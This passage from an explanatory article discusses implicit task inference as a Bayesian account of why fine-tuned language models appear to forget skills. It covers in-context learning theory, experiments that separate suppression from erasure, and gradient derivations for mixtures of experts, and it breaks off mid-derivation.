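# Implicit task inference as an explanation of apparent forgetting in fine-tuned language models

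## What are task inference and apparent forgetting?

Implicit task inference is a proposed explanation of why language models seem to lose old skills when developers train them on new material. Suppose a delivery company trains a general-purpose language model to label customer messages as "billing", "delivery" or "returns". The model becomes good at labelling. Then an employee asks it for the French for "Where is my parcel?", which it could easily translate before the extra training, and it replies "delivery". The model would score close to zero on a translation test because it labels the requests instead of translating them. Now suppose the employee puts three examples of finished translations above the same request, and the model replies in good French. Three examples are far too few to teach it French, so it could translate all along.

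### Training and prompting

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, developers repeatedly adjust the weights to make the model assign higher probability to the tokens that actually come next in a very broad collection of text. Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a narrower set of data. It is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT) when the data consists of example texts or answers and the objective is still next-token prediction, as with the labelled customer messages.

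In in-context learning, the user puts worked examples of a task, called demonstrations, into the prompt, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its weights. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) give an example using OpenAI's GPT-3 in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. Given a prompt that states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 assigns the highest probability to "Polish". A prompt with several demonstrations is called few-shot, and one with none is called zero-shot.

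People fine-tune models even when a few demonstrations would do, mostly because of cost. Demonstrations make prompts longer and every request more expensive, whereas fine-tuning puts the task into the weights once. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026) say fine-tuning remains standard practice for this reason, since it gives good zero-shot performance. People therefore mostly use fine-tuned models with short prompts, which carry little information about what the user wants.

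### A prompt as evidence about the task

A short prompt usually fits more than one task. "Where is my parcel?" could be a sentence to translate, a message to label or a question to answer. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, can be used to calculate how probable each task is given the prompt. The task prior is the probability of each task before the prompt is read. The prompt likelihood is how probable the prompt would be under a given task. The task posterior is the probability of each task after the prompt is read, and it equals the prior times the likelihood, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the tasks sum to one.

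Take just two tasks, translating and labelling. Say that the employee's exact request turns up nine times in a million translation prompts and once in a million labelling prompts. If both tasks are equally probable beforehand, the posterior for translation is 90%. Now let the prior be 99% for labelling and 1% for translation:

posterior for translation = (0.01 × 9) / (0.01 × 9 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.08

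The request has not changed, and it still favours translation nine to one. The prior favours labelling ninety-nine to one, and wins.

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) builds a formal model of in-context learning from a set of tasks, a prior over them, and a table of how probable each symbol is under each task. The model uses the same table to recognise a task and to perform it. For questions about forgetting, it helps to separate the two, so we use "competence" to mean how well a model does a task once it has inferred that task. The fine-tuned model in the invented case has high competence at French but assigns a low posterior probability to being asked for it.

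"Settled" and "judgement" are shorthand here. The inference is implicit, which means it appears only in how probable the model makes different continuations. The network need not contain anything like a list of tasks that is checked before each answer.

### Suppression and erasure

Catastrophic forgetting is the severe loss of earlier knowledge and skills when a neural network trains on new data. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, calling it catastrophic interference. Researchers have since reported it in image classifiers, systems that learn by trial and error, and large language models, according to *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026).

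The word "forgetting" can mean both a fall in a model's scores on old tests and the loss of what it once knew. Researchers infer the loss from the scores, and the inference can be wrong. A skill is suppressed if it no longer appears in the output although the model still contains what it needs for it, and erased if what the model needed is no longer in its weights. Apparent forgetting here means a fall in scores caused by suppression. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) call it "spurious forgetting" in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, and Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024) call it "pseudo forgetting" in *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*. Palit and colleagues point to a similar distinction in 1966 work by the psychologists Endel Tulving and Zena Pearlstone, who separated the information a person has stored from the information that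 person can retrieve.

Test accuracy can't be used to distinguish suppression from erasure, because it measures only whether the output matched the answer key. The reply "delivery" scores zero for French whether or not the weights still encode any French. A model could score 8% by attempting only one translation in twelve and getting it right, or by attempting every translation and nearly always failing. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* that a drop in any output-based metric does not imply that the model's internal representations have lost the information behind the behaviour.

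More detailed scoring does little to show whether a model has lost knowledge or only fails to use it. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) tracked individual questions rather than average scores across almost 30 combinations of model and training. They counted the answers that flipped from right to wrong and subtracted the flips that lucky guessing would produce on multiple-choice tests. They caution that the remaining flips may reflect a failure to elicit knowledge that the model still has.

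A drop in scores across many models doesn't establish forgetting either, because a flaw in a shared test affects all their scores. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of models fine-tuned to reason in Greek, found that commonsense scores fell by 3 percentage points in all twelve fine-tuned versions. The drop came from how the test elicited answers. The capability was intact, and only its expression in long-form answers had changed.

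Telling real forgetting from apparent forgetting requires testing for the skill in another way, such as using a different prompt, examining the model's internal states, or retraining it briefly. Zheng and colleagues used retraining. They trained a model on facts about 100,000 fictitious people, then on questions about those people, and then on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of this last stage, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. The researchers then retrained the model briefly on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half, where it again scored nearly 100%. Because the two halves did not overlap, the retraining could not simply have taught the model the test answers, so it must have still had the facts when its accuracy fell.

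If a test of this kind recovers a skill, the model kept at least part of it, provided that the prompt or the retraining did not supply the answer. Failure to recover the skill is only weak evidence that it was lost, since a better prompt might have worked.

### The account and where it comes from

Task inference is an explanation for suppression. A language model implicitly infers which task a prompt belongs to and then does that task. Fine-tuning raises the prior of the fine-tuned task so much that the model infers that task even from prompts for other tasks, while its ability to do the other tasks stays largely the same.

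The idea in the first of those sentences goes back to Xie and colleagues in 2021. They wanted to explain how GPT-3 could learn from lists of examples, not why models forget. GPT-3 had been trained only to continue documents, and lists of examples look very little like ordinary documents. Their explanation starts from the coherence of ordinary text. A Wikipedia biography, for example, tends to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the later sentences well, a network has to infer from the earlier ones what sort of document this is. Xie and colleagues call that hidden property the latent concept, and it corresponds to the task described above.

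A prompt that lists names and nationalities is unlike ordinary text, because a real biography would not go straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". But the examples still share a concept, and a network that has learned to infer concepts can find it. For a simplified kind of artificial text, Xie and colleagues proved that such a predictor approaches the best possible accuracy as demonstrations accumulate, provided the concepts are distinct enough. On this view, demonstrations teach the model little that is new, but help it infer which of the things it can already do the user wants.

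Lee and colleagues describe the Bayesian reading as one prominent line of work among several. Other researchers support a competing explanation, having shown that simplified versions of the transformer, the network design behind current language models, can run a learning algorithm such as gradient descent on the examples in the prompt.

In 2023 Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan applied the idea to fine-tuning, in a paper that appeared at ICLR 2024. Raghunathan had also co-written the 2021 paper. This account of their work relies on later papers that discuss it. According to Sun and colleagues, the "task inference" hypothesis is that fine-tuning biases a model toward its newly acquired capabilities rather than causing it to lose earlier ones. Harmon and colleagues similarly say that fine-tuning skews implicit task inference and does not erase capabilities.

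The later papers agree less about how well supported the hypothesis was by 2024. Sun and colleagues say the original paper's evidence came from synthetic data and small transformers, and that direct evidence from natural language and large models was missing. Palit and colleagues credit the same paper with showing that language models recover lost capabilities when the prompt changes. On either view, the case for the hypothesis now rests mainly on the experiments that followed.

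Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* that new functions "overshadow" old ones without overwriting them. Arora and colleagues put the hypothesis in its most testable form, suggesting that fine-tuning may only reweight the task priors and leave the knowledge of each task unchanged.

Suppression and task inference are easy to confuse, but a skill can be hidden for reasons other than a misread task, so evidence of suppression only partly supports task inference. *Training Prompt Matters* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, Zheng and colleagues, and Jiang and colleagues as if all three groups had found conflicts over which ability an input activates. All three do argue against overwriting. But in the biography experiment, the old and new tasks both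 involve answering questions about people, and it is not obvious which task the model would be mistaking for which.

### The rival: overwriting

The older explanation is simpler. A network keeps everything it has learned in one set of weights, and training on new data changes those weights with no regard for what they did before. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents it through the ordinary rule for a training step:

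θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇L_B(θ(old))

Here θ is the model's weights, L_B is its error on the new task B, ∇L_B is the direction in which that error rises fastest, and η is the step size. The rule doesn't include the old task A, so repeated steps can increase the error on A. From this, the guide concludes that the weights encoding A no longer exist and that only retraining can restore the skill.

The equation does not establish this conclusion. Erasure would raise the error on task A, but the delivery company would see the same rise if its model had retained all its French and treated each request as a message to label.

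*Collaborative Parameter Learning (2026)* reports a finer-grained result that has the same difficulty. It sorted questions into those a model already answered correctly and those it got wrong, trained the model on the second group, and measured forgetting on the first. The forgetting was concentrated among old questions whose gradients strongly opposed those of the new ones, meaning that a training step that reduced the error on a new question increased it on an old one. This is good evidence that weight updates for new questions interfere with old ones. It does not establish what the interference destroys, because forgetting was again measured by whether the model gave the right answer.

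Fine-tuning changes the weights under both explanations, since a shifted task prior has to be stored in them too. The explanations differ over which part of the model's ability the changes affect, and most sharply over what a prompt can do. If fine-tuning has overwritten the weights behind the delivery company's French, rewording the request will not restore it, and adding three finished translations to the prompt will help little, because three sentences are too few to learn French from. If the model has merely come to expect customer messages, a prompt that is clearly about translation can outweigh that expectation.

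## Do language models infer tasks as a Bayesian reasoner would?

The calculation for the delivery company assumed that a model combines its prior with the evidence in the prompt exactly as Bayes' theorem prescribes. If models do this, researchers can calculate how many demonstrations it takes to outweigh a prior that fine-tuning has shifted. If models only approximate it, the account can still explain why demonstrations help, but researchers can't use it to calculate how many are needed.

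### Text with a hidden concept

Xie and colleagues built the artificial text for their proof from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves through a sequence of hidden states, each of which emits a token. The probabilities for the next state are fixed and depend only on the current state. In a model of Wikipedia biographies, the states might be "name", "nationality" and "occupation", while the reader sees only "Albert Einstein", "German" and "physicist".

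Generating a document starts with drawing a concept at random from a prior. The concept fixes the probabilities of moving between hidden states, and the resulting hidden Markov model produces the whole document. A biography concept makes a nationality likely after a name, whereas a concept for lists of prize winners might make a year likely. The pretraining text mixes documents from all the concepts, without labels showing which concept each came from.

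A network that has learned this text perfectly must respond to a prompt according to the following rule:

p(output | prompt) = sum over concepts of p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

Each concept implies a prediction, and the network averages these predictions, weighting each by the concept's posterior probability. Nobody has to program this in, because any other rule would predict the text less well on average.

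Suppose a prompt contains n demonstrations of one concept, separated by a delimiter such as a line break. The odds of the right concept against a rival start at the ratio of their priors, and each demonstration multiplies them by some factor. If that factor is three on average, ten demonstrations multiply the odds by about 59,000. The rival's weight shrinks exponentially with n, and eventually the right concept alone determines the prediction.

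Standard theorems guarantee this kind of convergence when the observations are independent and come from the distribution that the reasoner assumes. A prompt meets neither condition. The network treats it as one continuous document, in which the transitions between demonstrations are improbable under every concept. If these transitions are more probable under a wrong concept than under the right one, each counts as evidence for the wrong concept. Adding demonstrations doesn't fix this, because it also adds transitions.

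Xie and colleagues dealt with the problem by putting a limit on how misleading the joins can be. For demonstrations of k tokens each, the prediction converges on the right answer if the following holds for every rival concept:

KL_1 + KL_2 + … + KL_k > ε_start + ε_delim

KL_j is a Kullback–Leibler divergence that measures how much better, on average and in log probability, the right concept predicts the j-th token of a demonstration than the rival does. The two terms on the right are upper bounds on the error from the unnatural start of each demonstration and from the delimiter. Longer demonstrations make the concept easier to identify because they add terms on the left but none on the right. The input tokens provide evidence, as does the pairing of input and answer. If a rival is too similar to the right concept for the condition to hold, it also implies similar answers, and the extra error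 still falls roughly in proportion to 1/k.

The proof assumes that the right concept was present in pretraining and that the predictor fits the pretraining text exactly. To test trained networks, Xie and colleagues generated a small dataset called GINC, with five equally probable concepts, 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens. They trained transformers and LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token at a time, and gave them up to 64 demonstrations of 3 to 10 tokens. Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the demonstrations, as the theory predicts. Demonstrations didn't help when the researchers pretrained on a single concept or on text with random transitions, or when the prompts came from five concepts absent from pretraining. These results suggest that demonstrations in GINC help the network select a concept it already has rather than learn a new one.

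Some results fit the theory less well. With the smallest vocabulary, an LSTM answered 96% of prompts correctly and the best transformer 85%, although the LSTM was slightly worse at predicting held-out pretraining text. Accuracy on prompts must therefore depend on more than how well a network has learned the pretraining text. Reordering the same four demonstrations changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. The theory allows for some effect of order, because the transitions between demonstrations change, but these swings are large.

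In one version of GINC, prompts with no demonstrations gave higher accuracy than prompts with a few, and accuracy recovered only as more were added. Xie and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar format initially interferes with the network's predictions. A fine-tuned model's failure after one or two demonstrations is therefore weak evidence that it has lost a skill.

### Measuring the odds in real models

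Nobody has a list of the concepts in a commercial language model, so researchers choose problems where they can list the candidate concepts. Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, showed GPT-3.5 sequences of coin flips, such as heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails, and asked whether each came from a random process or a non-random algorithm. For each of nine repeating patterns, the model was highly confident that a short sequence was random, but past a certain length it abruptly became confident that the sequence was not random.

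A Bayesian reasoner would do much the same. Each flip that fits the repeating pattern has a probability of one under that pattern and one half under a fair coin, so it doubles the odds in favour of the pattern. Enough such flips outweigh any initial odds in favour of "random". Bigelow and colleagues interpret the abruptness of the switch as a sign that the model settles on one best hypothesis instead of averaging over several. The curve alone is weak evidence for that, since averaging over two hypotheses whose odds keep doubling also produces a fairly sudden switch.

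When asked to generate random coin flips itself, GPT-3.5 avoided long runs of heads or tails, much as people do. It evidently inferred the task correctly but had limited ability to perform it.

A later study put the odds into a formula. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, whether it would say various statements. Before each question they placed up to 128 demonstrations whose answers fitted a persona, such as a psychopath, that the model would not normally adopt. They combined this with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the numbers that the network computes while processing a prompt. To get the vector, they took the average of these numbers on prompts that express the persona and subtracted the average on contrasting prompts. Their formula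 for the odds of the persona against its absence is:

log odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

Here m is the strength of the steering and a is the model's sensitivity to it. The constant b is the log odds with no steering and no demonstrations, so it serves as the prior. N is the number of demonstrations, γ sets how much evidence they provide, and α sets how quickly the evidence from each additional one diminishes.

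This tailing off can greatly increase the number of demonstrations a model needs. As an invented example, suppose b is −6, γ is 1 and there is no steering. If α is 0, the persona reaches even odds after 6 demonstrations. If α is 0.5, it takes 36, because the square root of N has to reach 6. Lowering b to −9 would then raise the number to 81. On the task-inference account, fine-tuning on another task would lower b in this way.

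The researchers fitted the four constants and then predicted behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fitting. Predicted and actual probabilities correlated at 0.98, averaged over five personas. The correlation was 0.97 for the number of demonstrations at which the persona becomes the more probable option. These fits are very good, but they are to averaged behaviour and cover only choices between two options. Steering had no clear effect in some other models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct, and the formula fails when the steering is very strong.

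The fit shows that the effects of steering and demonstrations add in log odds. Steering may work by editing a prior that the network stores, but other mechanisms could also add a constant. The rule is also not quite what Bayes' theorem gives for independent demonstrations, where each counts equally and α is zero.

### Learning tasks that were never in training

The GINC experiments suggested that demonstrations can only select a task that the network saw in pretraining. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* that this depends on how many tasks the network saw. They trained transformers from scratch on linear regression, where each task is a hidden list of eight weights. Each result is the weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. The network sees up to 16 examples of inputs with their results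 and has to predict the next result.

For this problem, we can write down the ideal Bayesian predictor for the training tasks. It compares the examples with every list of weights in the training set and averages the lists, counting those that fit better more heavily. Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, instead considers all possible lists of weights, and is the ideal Bayesian predictor when the prior is a bell curve over all of them.

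Networks trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved like the predictor for their training tasks and did badly on new ones. With more tasks, their predictions moved towards ridge regression. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more training on the same tasks generally moved the network back towards the predictor for those tasks. Above the threshold, more training brought it even closer to ridge regression, although the predictor for the training tasks would have had a lower training error. Raventós and colleagues also tested whether the network had simply stored its training tasks imprecisely, but it did better on new tasks than even the best predictor based on imprecise versions of the training tasks.

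Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, argue that such a network is still Bayesian but has a different prior. They trained transformers on three kinds of problem, including linear regression. A weighted average of two Bayesian predictors, one for the training tasks and one for the wider population they came from, matched the networks' outputs almost perfectly. They propose that training favours whichever predictor has the better trade-off between accuracy and complexity, and that a predictor that memorises thousands of separate tasks is complex. This explains the threshold convincingly, but it weakens the claim that the network is Bayesian, because the prior no longer follows from the mix of training tasks alone.

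The difference between selecting and learning also appears inside networks. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences from Markov chains, which are like hidden Markov models with visible states. Networks trained on few chains developed a circuit that identifies the chain behind a sequence and retrieves its transition probabilities from the weights. Those trained on many chains developed an induction head, a circuit that needs no stored knowledge of the task because it finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol in the prompt and uses what followed them to predict the next symbol.

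This complicates the use of demonstrations as a test for forgetting. When a fine-tuned model can do a lost task again after seeing demonstrations, it may have retrieved the old skill or worked the task out from the prompt. The ambiguity is small for translation into French, but a few dozen demonstrations might teach a model to sort messages into three categories from scratch. Giving the same demonstrations to a model that never had the skill would help distinguish these explanations.

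### A consistency test

Researchers can also test for Bayesian behaviour without knowing a model's prior. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests for the martingale property, which every Bayesian predictor has when the order of the data carries no information. The paper's example is a trial of a headache drug. Halfway through, someone asks a language model how likely the next patient is to recover. The model could answer at once or first make up results for some of the remaining patients. Made-up results add no information, so on average the second answer should equal the first.

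Suppose 30 of 50 patients have recovered. A Bayesian who began by treating all recovery rates as equally probable would put the next patient's chance at 31/52, or 59.6%. If that reasoner imagines one more recovery, the estimate rises to 32/53, and if it imagines a failure, the estimate falls to 31/53. Weighted by how likely each imagined outcome is, the average is

(31/52) × (32/53) + (21/52) × (31/53) = 31/52

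which is where it started. A predictor whose average moves is treating its own inventions as evidence. Falck and colleagues call this "introspective hallucinations".

Falck and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and several GPT models. Given 50 coin-flip outcomes, most models passed when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception, but failures were more common when they generated 100. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a small diagnostic problem posed in words. The uncertainty of Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly than a Bayesian's would as data accumulated. They conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

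The failures on long sequences are the weakest evidence because, as Falck and colleagues point out, small chances of error add up over many steps. If a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, it will make at least one in 22% of 25-step sequences and 63% of 100-step ones. In the coin-flip experiments, GPT-3 did better than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the researchers suggest that the newer models' training to follow instructions may be responsible. If so, fine-tuning can change how a model responds to evidence, as well as its prior.

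Later work suggests that the departures are often small or short-lived. In *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in the context. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Stable averages are necessary for the martingale property but don't prove it.

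In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that language models are not exact Bayesians, because their predictions change when interchangeable examples are reordered. They then measured how far the models fall short of the ideal. After 256 examples of simple random sequences, two Qwen2.5 models had a loss 0.011 to 0.039 bits higher than the ideal Bayesian's when predicting the next symbol, where a fair coin flip carries one bit. The gap was wider on harder problems. On regression with two inputs, it was 0.32 bits for the smaller model after 100 examples.

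All these consistency tests concern estimates within a single task, such as the bias of a coin. The task-inference account of forgetting is about choosing between tasks, such as translating and labelling. A model could be good at one kind of inference and poor at the other, so the persona experiments are more relevant to this account.

### A strong and a weak reading

The claim that language models infer tasks has a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, a model's output probabilities are those that Bayes' theorem gives for a fixed prior over tasks and fixed prompt likelihoods, and fine-tuning changes the prior. On the weak reading, something in the network selects among skills in response to the prompt, by whatever calculation, and fine-tuning biases the selection towards the fine-tuned task.

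The strong reading is not exactly true for the models tested so far. Even in theory, it holds exactly only for a network trained on sequences from tasks drawn from a prior, with unlimited data, unlimited capacity and perfect optimisation (Baker, Pathak and colleagues, 2026, *Elicitation without Backpropagation*). It is a good approximation for simple sequences and two-way choices between personas. The weak reading has better support, including a circuit in small networks that does what this reading describes, but there is less direct evidence that fine-tuning biases such a circuit in large models.

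Most of the qualitative claims about forgetting depend only on the weak reading. A biased selector is enough to explain why a fine-tuned model can score near zero on a task it can still do, why a prompt that points more clearly to the old task might restore performance, and why performance should drop most on prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data.

The quantitative claims depend on the strong reading being at least approximately true. One is that a known shift in the prior determines how many extra demonstrations a model needs. Another is that fine-tuning lowers the log odds of an old task by the same amount for every prompt, so a measurement on one prompt predicts the result for another. Researchers also rely on the strong reading when they fit Bayesian curves to fine-tuned models to distinguish a changed prior from changed knowledge.

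The claim that enough demonstrations in the prompt must bring back any skill still in the weights also assumes that the model infers tasks as a Bayesian would. Under Bayes' theorem, enough evidence overcomes any prior short of complete certainty. If the model's task inference only resembles Bayesian inference, it could stop responding to demonstrations after a certain number, and then no prompt could recover the skill even if it is intact.

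## How can a changed task prior hide a skill that is still there?

A fine-tuned model's scores on an old task can collapse when only its task inference has changed. Two formulas separate that inference from performance:

p(y | x) = sum over tasks T of p(y | x, T) × p(T | x)

p(T | x) ∝ p(x | T) × ρ(T)

Here x is the prompt, y is the output, and ∝ means "is proportional to". ρ(T) is the prior of task T, p(x | T) is the prompt likelihood, and p(T | x) is the task posterior. p(y | x, T) is the probability of the output given the prompt and task T. If the model is competent at the task, most of this probability is on correct answers. The first formula is the averaging rule from Xie and colleagues' theory, with tasks in place of concepts.

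### Three things fine-tuning could change

Fine-tuning could change the prior, the prompt likelihoods or the competence. If it changes the prior, the delivery company's model assigns a high probability to the message-labeling task before it processes any of the prompt.

A change in the prompt likelihoods alters what the model treats as a typical prompt for each task. After fine-tuning on thousands of messages about parcels, it might treat "Where is my parcel?" as much more typical of labelling than before. Translation then becomes a less probable task for that sentence, but its probability for "The cat is asleep" hardly falls.

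The model has lost the skill only if fine-tuning damages its competence at translation, in which case it still infers that the employee wants French but writes bad French. If fine-tuning instead changes the prior or the prompt likelihoods, the model would translate as well as before if it inferred the right task.

Assuming that labelling never produces a correct translation, the chance of a correct answer is the posterior probability of the translation task multiplied by the model's competence at translation. A low score can therefore come from a low posterior or from low competence.

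Many tests also use the model's most probable answer instead of sampling one, which can make a small change look like a complete loss of the skill. If labelling has a posterior of 55% on every prompt, a label may be the most probable answer every time. The model then scores zero on translation, even though translation has a posterior of 45%.

In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models to estimate the nutritional content of meals described in English. Given the prompt "Hello, world!", a fine-tuned model replied with a carbohydrate value, which looks very much like a misreading of the task. The models recognised 98.8% of non-food prompts as unrelated to food before fine-tuning, but only 22.6% afterwards.

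Tang and colleagues explain their results with a mixture of this kind over domains such as nutrition and mathematics. They assume that the outputs within each domain stay fixed and only the posterior over domains changes. Their remedy doesn't test this assumption. They give the fine-tuned model's answer to the original model, which writes the final reply, and this brings the recognition rate back to 98.0%. But the original model never had the problem, so the recovery doesn't show whether the fine-tuned model still had the skill.

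### How far the curve moves

Suppose that fine-tuning lowers the odds of translation against labelling from 1:4 to 1:10,000, and that each demonstration of a translation multiplies the odds by 5. These invented numbers give the following posteriors for translation:

| Demonstrations | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 56% | 0.05% |
| 2 | 86% | 0.25% |
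| 3 | 97% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 24% |
| 6 | over 99.9% | 61% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 97.5% |

Before fine-tuning, two demonstrations raise the posterior to 86%. Afterwards, three demonstrations raise the odds only to 125:10,000, a posterior of about 1%. A researcher who stopped there would probably conclude that the model had lost its French. Six demonstrations raise the posterior to about 61% and eight to about 97.5%, even though the model's ability to translate has not changed.

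The size of the shift follows from taking logarithms. After n demonstrations,

log odds = ln(prior odds) + n × ln 5

Fine-tuning has divided the prior odds by 2,500, which lowers the log odds by ln 2,500, or about 7.8. Each demonstration adds ln 5, or about 1.6, so reaching any given posterior takes ln 2,500 / ln 5 ≈ 4.9 extra demonstrations. Plotted against the number of demonstrations, the log odds before and after fine-tuning are parallel lines with slope ln 5. The posterior follows the same S-shaped curve in both cases, but fine-tuning shifts it 4.9 demonstrations to the right.

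In this model, the number of extra demonstrations needed grows with the logarithm of the change in the odds, so even an extreme prior takes relatively few demonstrations to overcome. Dividing the odds by a further 10,000 would add only 5.7 demonstrations.

Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, proved a related result that does not require the examples to be independent. For an ideal Bayesian predictor, they measured how far the tasks favoured by its posterior are, on average, from the true task. This error is at most a constant times ln(1/prior) divided by the number of examples, plus terms that hardly depend on the prior. Lowering a prior from 1/5 to 1/10,001 raises ln(1/prior) from 1.6 to 9.2, so it takes 5.7 times as many examples to shrink the prior's contribution to the bound to the same size. If the prior is zero, the error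 does not vanish, however many examples the prompt contains.

This is an upper bound, so actual recovery could be faster. Azizian and Hasan also studied the prior from pretraining and did not fine-tune any models. But their experiments show that the prior matters in trained networks. Given unlimited training tasks, transformers trained with a larger share of unusual tasks did better on test tasks far from the typical ones.

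The learning curve moves sideways without changing shape only if every demonstration adds the same amount of evidence. In the persona experiments by Bigelow and colleagues, steering towards a persona moved the curve left and steering away from it moved the curve right. Later demonstrations add less evidence in their formula, so the curve keeps its shape only when plotted against N^(1−α). When plotted against the number of demonstrations, N, it stretches as well as shifts.

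Changes in the prompt likelihoods or in competence would affect the curve differently. If the prior stays at 1:4 but each demonstration now only doubles the odds, the slope falls, and translation needs five demonstrations to reach 89%. If demonstrations no longer favour translation, adding more won't help, even though the model's French is intact. Damage to competence lowers the maximum score, so a model with a competence of 30% will never score much above 30%, however high a probability it assigns to the right task.

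These differences are harder to see in Arora and colleagues' model, because the same table of probabilities determines both recognition and performance. Suppose the table gives a correct translation a probability of 0.9 under translation and 0.18 under labelling. Each demonstration multiplies the odds of translation over labelling by 5, and the curve levels off at 0.9. If fine-tuning lowers the 0.9 to 0.36, the curve levels off at 0.36 and the multiplier falls to 2. A loss of competence therefore makes the curve lower and flatter. Arora and colleagues fitted such curves to models before and after further training to see which terms had changed.

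### Why training might spare old skills

The example assumes that fine-tuning changes the prior and leaves competence alone. One argument for this comes from mixtures of experts, networks in which several sub-networks, called experts, each make a prediction and a gating network weights the predictions. *Mixtures-of-Experts* (Jacobs, 2008) derives how training changes the gate and the experts. *Mixture Density Networks* (Bishop, 1994) had already derived the same rule for the mixing weights, but with the opposite sign because Bishop minimises an error instead of maximising a probability.

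To apply the rule to fine-tuning, give each task a logit s_T, a raw score that the softmax function turns into a prior:

ρ(T) = exp(s_T) / sum over tasks U of exp(s_U)

Each task also has its own parameters θ_T, which determine its prompt likelihoods and its competence. For a training text d, consisting of a prompt and its answer, the model's probability is

p(d) = sum over tasks T of ρ(T) × p(d | T)

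Training adjusts the logits and parameters to increase log p(d). Let h_T be the posterior of task T given the whole text, including the answer:

h_T = ρ(T) × p(d | T) / p(d)

Raising s_T increases the prior of T and reduces all the others. Its slope is ρ(T) × (1 − ρ(T)) for T itself and −ρ(U) × ρ(T) for any other task U. Multiplying each slope by p(d | T) or p(d | U), adding them up and dividing by p(d) gives the gradient on the logit. The gradient on the task's own parameters follows from the chain rule:

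gradient on s_T = h_T − ρ(T)

gradient on θ_T = h_T × (gradient of log p(d | T))

The gradient on a task's prior logit is the task's posterior minus its prior, and the gradient on the task's own parameters is scaled by its posterior. When a task is absent from the fine-tuning data, its posterior is close to zero on every training text. Training therefore lowers the task's prior but barely changes the parameters that perform it.

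At the delivery company's first training step, the prior for translation is 20%, and the training text is a customer message followed by the label "delivery". If this text is 1,000 times less probable under translation than under labelling, the posterior for translation is about 0.00025. The gradient on the translation logit is then 0.00025 − 0.2, or about −0.2. The gradient on the French translation skill is multiplied by 0.00025, so it is 4,000 times weaker than if the text had certainly been a translation.

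The gradient on the logit gets weaker too, because it is roughly equal to the remaining prior. With plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate, the odds against translation eventually grow only in proportion to the number of steps. Ten times as much training then makes those odds about ten times larger, which adds 1.4 demonstrations to the number needed.

Developers often calculate the fine-tuning error only on the answers and take the prompts as given. Jacobs's derivation fits this case directly, because its "prior" is the probability of each expert after the input is known but before the output is, and its posterior also takes the output into account. Competence at absent tasks still gets almost no gradient. But the logarithm of a task's prompt likelihood now has exactly the same gradient as its prior logit, because the two are added together. Fine-tuning could therefore make the model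 worse at recognising translation requests that resemble customer messages, with a smaller effect on other requests.

The small posterior protects the French less than the derivation suggests when the model is trained with Adam, a common optimiser for language models. Adam divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of its recent size, so a gradient that is consistently 4,000 times weaker can still produce a step of almost normal size.

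The derivation also requires the model to assign the new texts to the right task. If the model has never labelled customer messages, an existing skill, such as answering questions, may at first explain the training texts best. Training then changes that skill because its posterior is high.

Wu, Zhang and Raghunathan (2026), in *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning*, analyse this problem with two linear experts, A for an old task and B for a new one. On inputs for the new task, the gate gives expert A a weight of ε and expert B a weight of 1 − ε. The network blends the two predictions and trains on the squared error. The ratio of the gradient on A to the gradient on B is

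ε / (1 − ε)

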